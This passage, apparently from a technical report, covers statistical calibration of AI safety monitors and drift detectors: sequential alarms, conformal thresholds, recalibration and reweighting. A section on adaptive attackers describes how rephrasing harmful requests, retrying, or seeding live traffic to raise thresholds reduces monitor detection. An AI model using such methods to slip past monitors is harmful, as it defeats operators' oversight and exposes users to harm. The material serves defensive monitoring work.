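Suppose the homework assistant's normal failure rate is 5% and its operator fears a rise to 10%. The operator starts with $M_0=1$. Each failure multiplies $M$ by 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. At a true rate of 5%, the average factor is exactly 1. The operator can therefore check $M$ after every conversation and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after roughly 160 graded conversations on average.

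This guarantee again holds only if the baseline is known. If the 5% baseline was estimated from 20 failures in 400 trials, the true rate could easily be 6.5%, and the chance of an eventual false alarm would then be more than a third.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) deals with such estimation error for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A second model scores each step, and the method has to use these scores to stop runs that will fail without stopping too many that would succeed. It estimates how many times more common the scores so far are among failing runs than among successful ones. It then finds the highest value this ratio reaches in each run of a separate calibration set of successful runs, and applies the binomial rule to those values. The limit is valid even if the ratio is poorly estimated, because the method applies the same estimated formula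 to the calibration runs and to new runs.

The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer, with a target false alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with a fixed cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a ranked limit (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
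| Raw score with a ranked limit | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator met its false alarm target on all six datasets. The variant that uses Ville's limit exceeded the target on some, which Sadhuka and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated ratio. It is less clear that the ratio works better than raw scores, since a simple threshold did about as well in Schirmer and colleagues' comparison.

The 40% target and most of the others tested are far too loose for a safety monitor. With the settings used in the experiments, a 1% target needs at least 765 successful calibration runs, and a 0.1% target needs about 10,200. The guarantee covers repeated looks at one run, but not repeated tests of whether traffic has changed from day to day. It fails if new runs differ from the calibration runs, for example because they are longer.

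A drift monitor, which does look for changes in traffic, can also set its threshold by ranking maxima. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest scores with a fixed reference sample after every new prompt. Leong recorded the largest value of the statistic in each of 50 normal streams and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those maxima. On 200 further normal streams for each of four classifiers, false alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Some of that range is ordinary calibration error, because 50 streams are too few to locate a 97th percentile accurately.

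### Attackers who respond to the monitor

A false alarm guarantee concerns only benign conversations, so it still holds when attackers change theirs, but the detection rate can fall sharply. Suppose attackers learn to phrase their requests so that harmful conversations with the homework assistant score 50 on average instead of 60. At a threshold of 53.3, detection falls from 75% to 37%. If the average falls to 40, detection falls to 9%. The false alarm rate stays at 1% in each case, so checking benign traffic would not reveal the change.

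Kramár and colleagues measured a milder version of this. Their rolling attention probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but it missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. The rewriting model got no feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker could probably evade it more often.

Attacks designed after calibration are not exchangeable with the attacks in the calibration data, so nothing in this report restores a guarantee for them. Red-teaming and retraining can raise the detection rate for new attacks, but the next attacker will again look for what the monitor misses. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 75% chance of detection, an attacker who makes five has a 76% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. But those five attempts set off an average of 3.75 alarms, so an operator who counts alarms per account can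 still stop many of these attackers.

### Recalibration, reweighting and separate thresholds

The most direct remedy for changed inputs is to recalibrate on live traffic, but live traffic contains unlabeled harmful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, this barely affects a 1% threshold, but if one in 100 is, flagging the top 1% of all traffic raises the homework monitor's threshold from 53.3 to 56.7 and lowers detection from 75% to 63%. An attacker with many accounts could deliberately raise the threshold this way.

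Some methods recalibrate after every case. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts upper limits on the cost of AI conversations, which should hold 90% of the time. Limits calibrated on short conversations held 98.8% of the time on long ones, so the shift made them too cautious. Moving the limit slightly after each success or failure brought the rate back to 90.0%. This works for costs because the true cost is soon known, but the operator of a safety monitor seldom learns whether an unflagged conversation was harmful.

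A shadow deployment avoids some of these problems. The monitor scores live traffic, but its alarms have no effect on users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a million queries produce 500 flags, few enough for people to review them all and count the false ones. Because almost all traffic is benign, dividing that count by a million gives an accurate false alarm rate for real user inputs. Reviewers learn little about misses, because they would have to find a few harmful queries among the other 999,500.

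Reweighting keeps the old calibration data but counts each case according to how much more common its kind has become. If chemistry questions rise from 5% to 20% of the homework assistant's traffic, each chemistry question in the calibration data counts four times as much as before. This restores the average guarantee if the weights are right and chemistry questions still score as they used to.

Both conditions can fail. Leong estimated weights by training a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones using their embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the old and new inputs perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. On one type of shift, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for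 another.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example where even perfect weights would not help. A language model produced sets of answers that should have contained the right one 90% of the time, but the rate fell to 74% when other models unanimously supported a wrong answer. The questions were the same, so there was no change in inputs for the weights to correct.

Separate thresholds for short and long prompts, or for different languages, prevent a high false-alarm rate on one type of input from being hidden in the average, but they need more data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much for a system that must be shown to be correct in at least 90% of the outputs it lets through. If the true figure is 95%, one group needs 179 calibration cases for an 80% chance of passing the test. Fifty groups tested together need 450 each, or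 22,500 in total. If the true figure is only 91%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. An operator of a monitor could reasonably start with separate thresholds for the few input types whose scores differ most, such as very long prompts.

Operators also need to notice when a threshold has stopped working. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), models calibrated on one set of network traffic returned an empty set of possible labels for at least 96% of cases from another. Under the calibration conditions, that should have happened at most 10% of the time, so an operator could easily see the failure without knowing the correct labels. A jump in false alarms is just as easy to see. The averaged Gemini probe failed without either sign. It missed nearly every long attack, while its flag rate on long benign prompts fell.

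A drift monitor can help, but it also needs representative calibration data. Leong's monitor gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until it was recalibrated on similar traffic.

### Whether the small correction still matters

The next table sets the errors from estimating a threshold beside some of the errors in this section.

| Source of error | Expected rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
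| Normal cutoff fitted to 1,000 scores | 0.1% false alarms | 0.103% |
| Uncorrected threshold from 1,000 ranked scores | 1% false alarms | 1.1% on average |
| Normal cutoff fitted to 20 scores | 1% false alarms | 1.8% |
| WildChat thresholds on Anthropic's traffic | 0.1% flagged | 0.073% and 0.038% |
| Nightly test repeated for 30 nights | 5% false rejections | 79% |
| Moving-average Gemini probe on long prompts | 1.0% false alarms | 13.6% |
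| Averaged Gemini probe on long attacks | 13.7% missed | 99.1% |

A developer with a thousand or more calibration cases and a day to spare should spend it collecting more representative conversations. But the correction takes only a few minutes, and it matters more when the developer responds to changed data by recalibrating often or setting separate thresholds, because both leave fewer cases per threshold. For example, an operator might set a new threshold each week from 200 benign long conversations, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. Leaving two scores above the threshold gives an average false alarm rate of 1.5%, while the corrected rule leaves one and gives 1.0%.

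Tests for drift also need the correction. An operator who treats an estimated threshold as exact will too often find a statistically significant rise in false alarms when nothing has changed, and investigating those apparent rises would soon take longer than calculating the right critical value.
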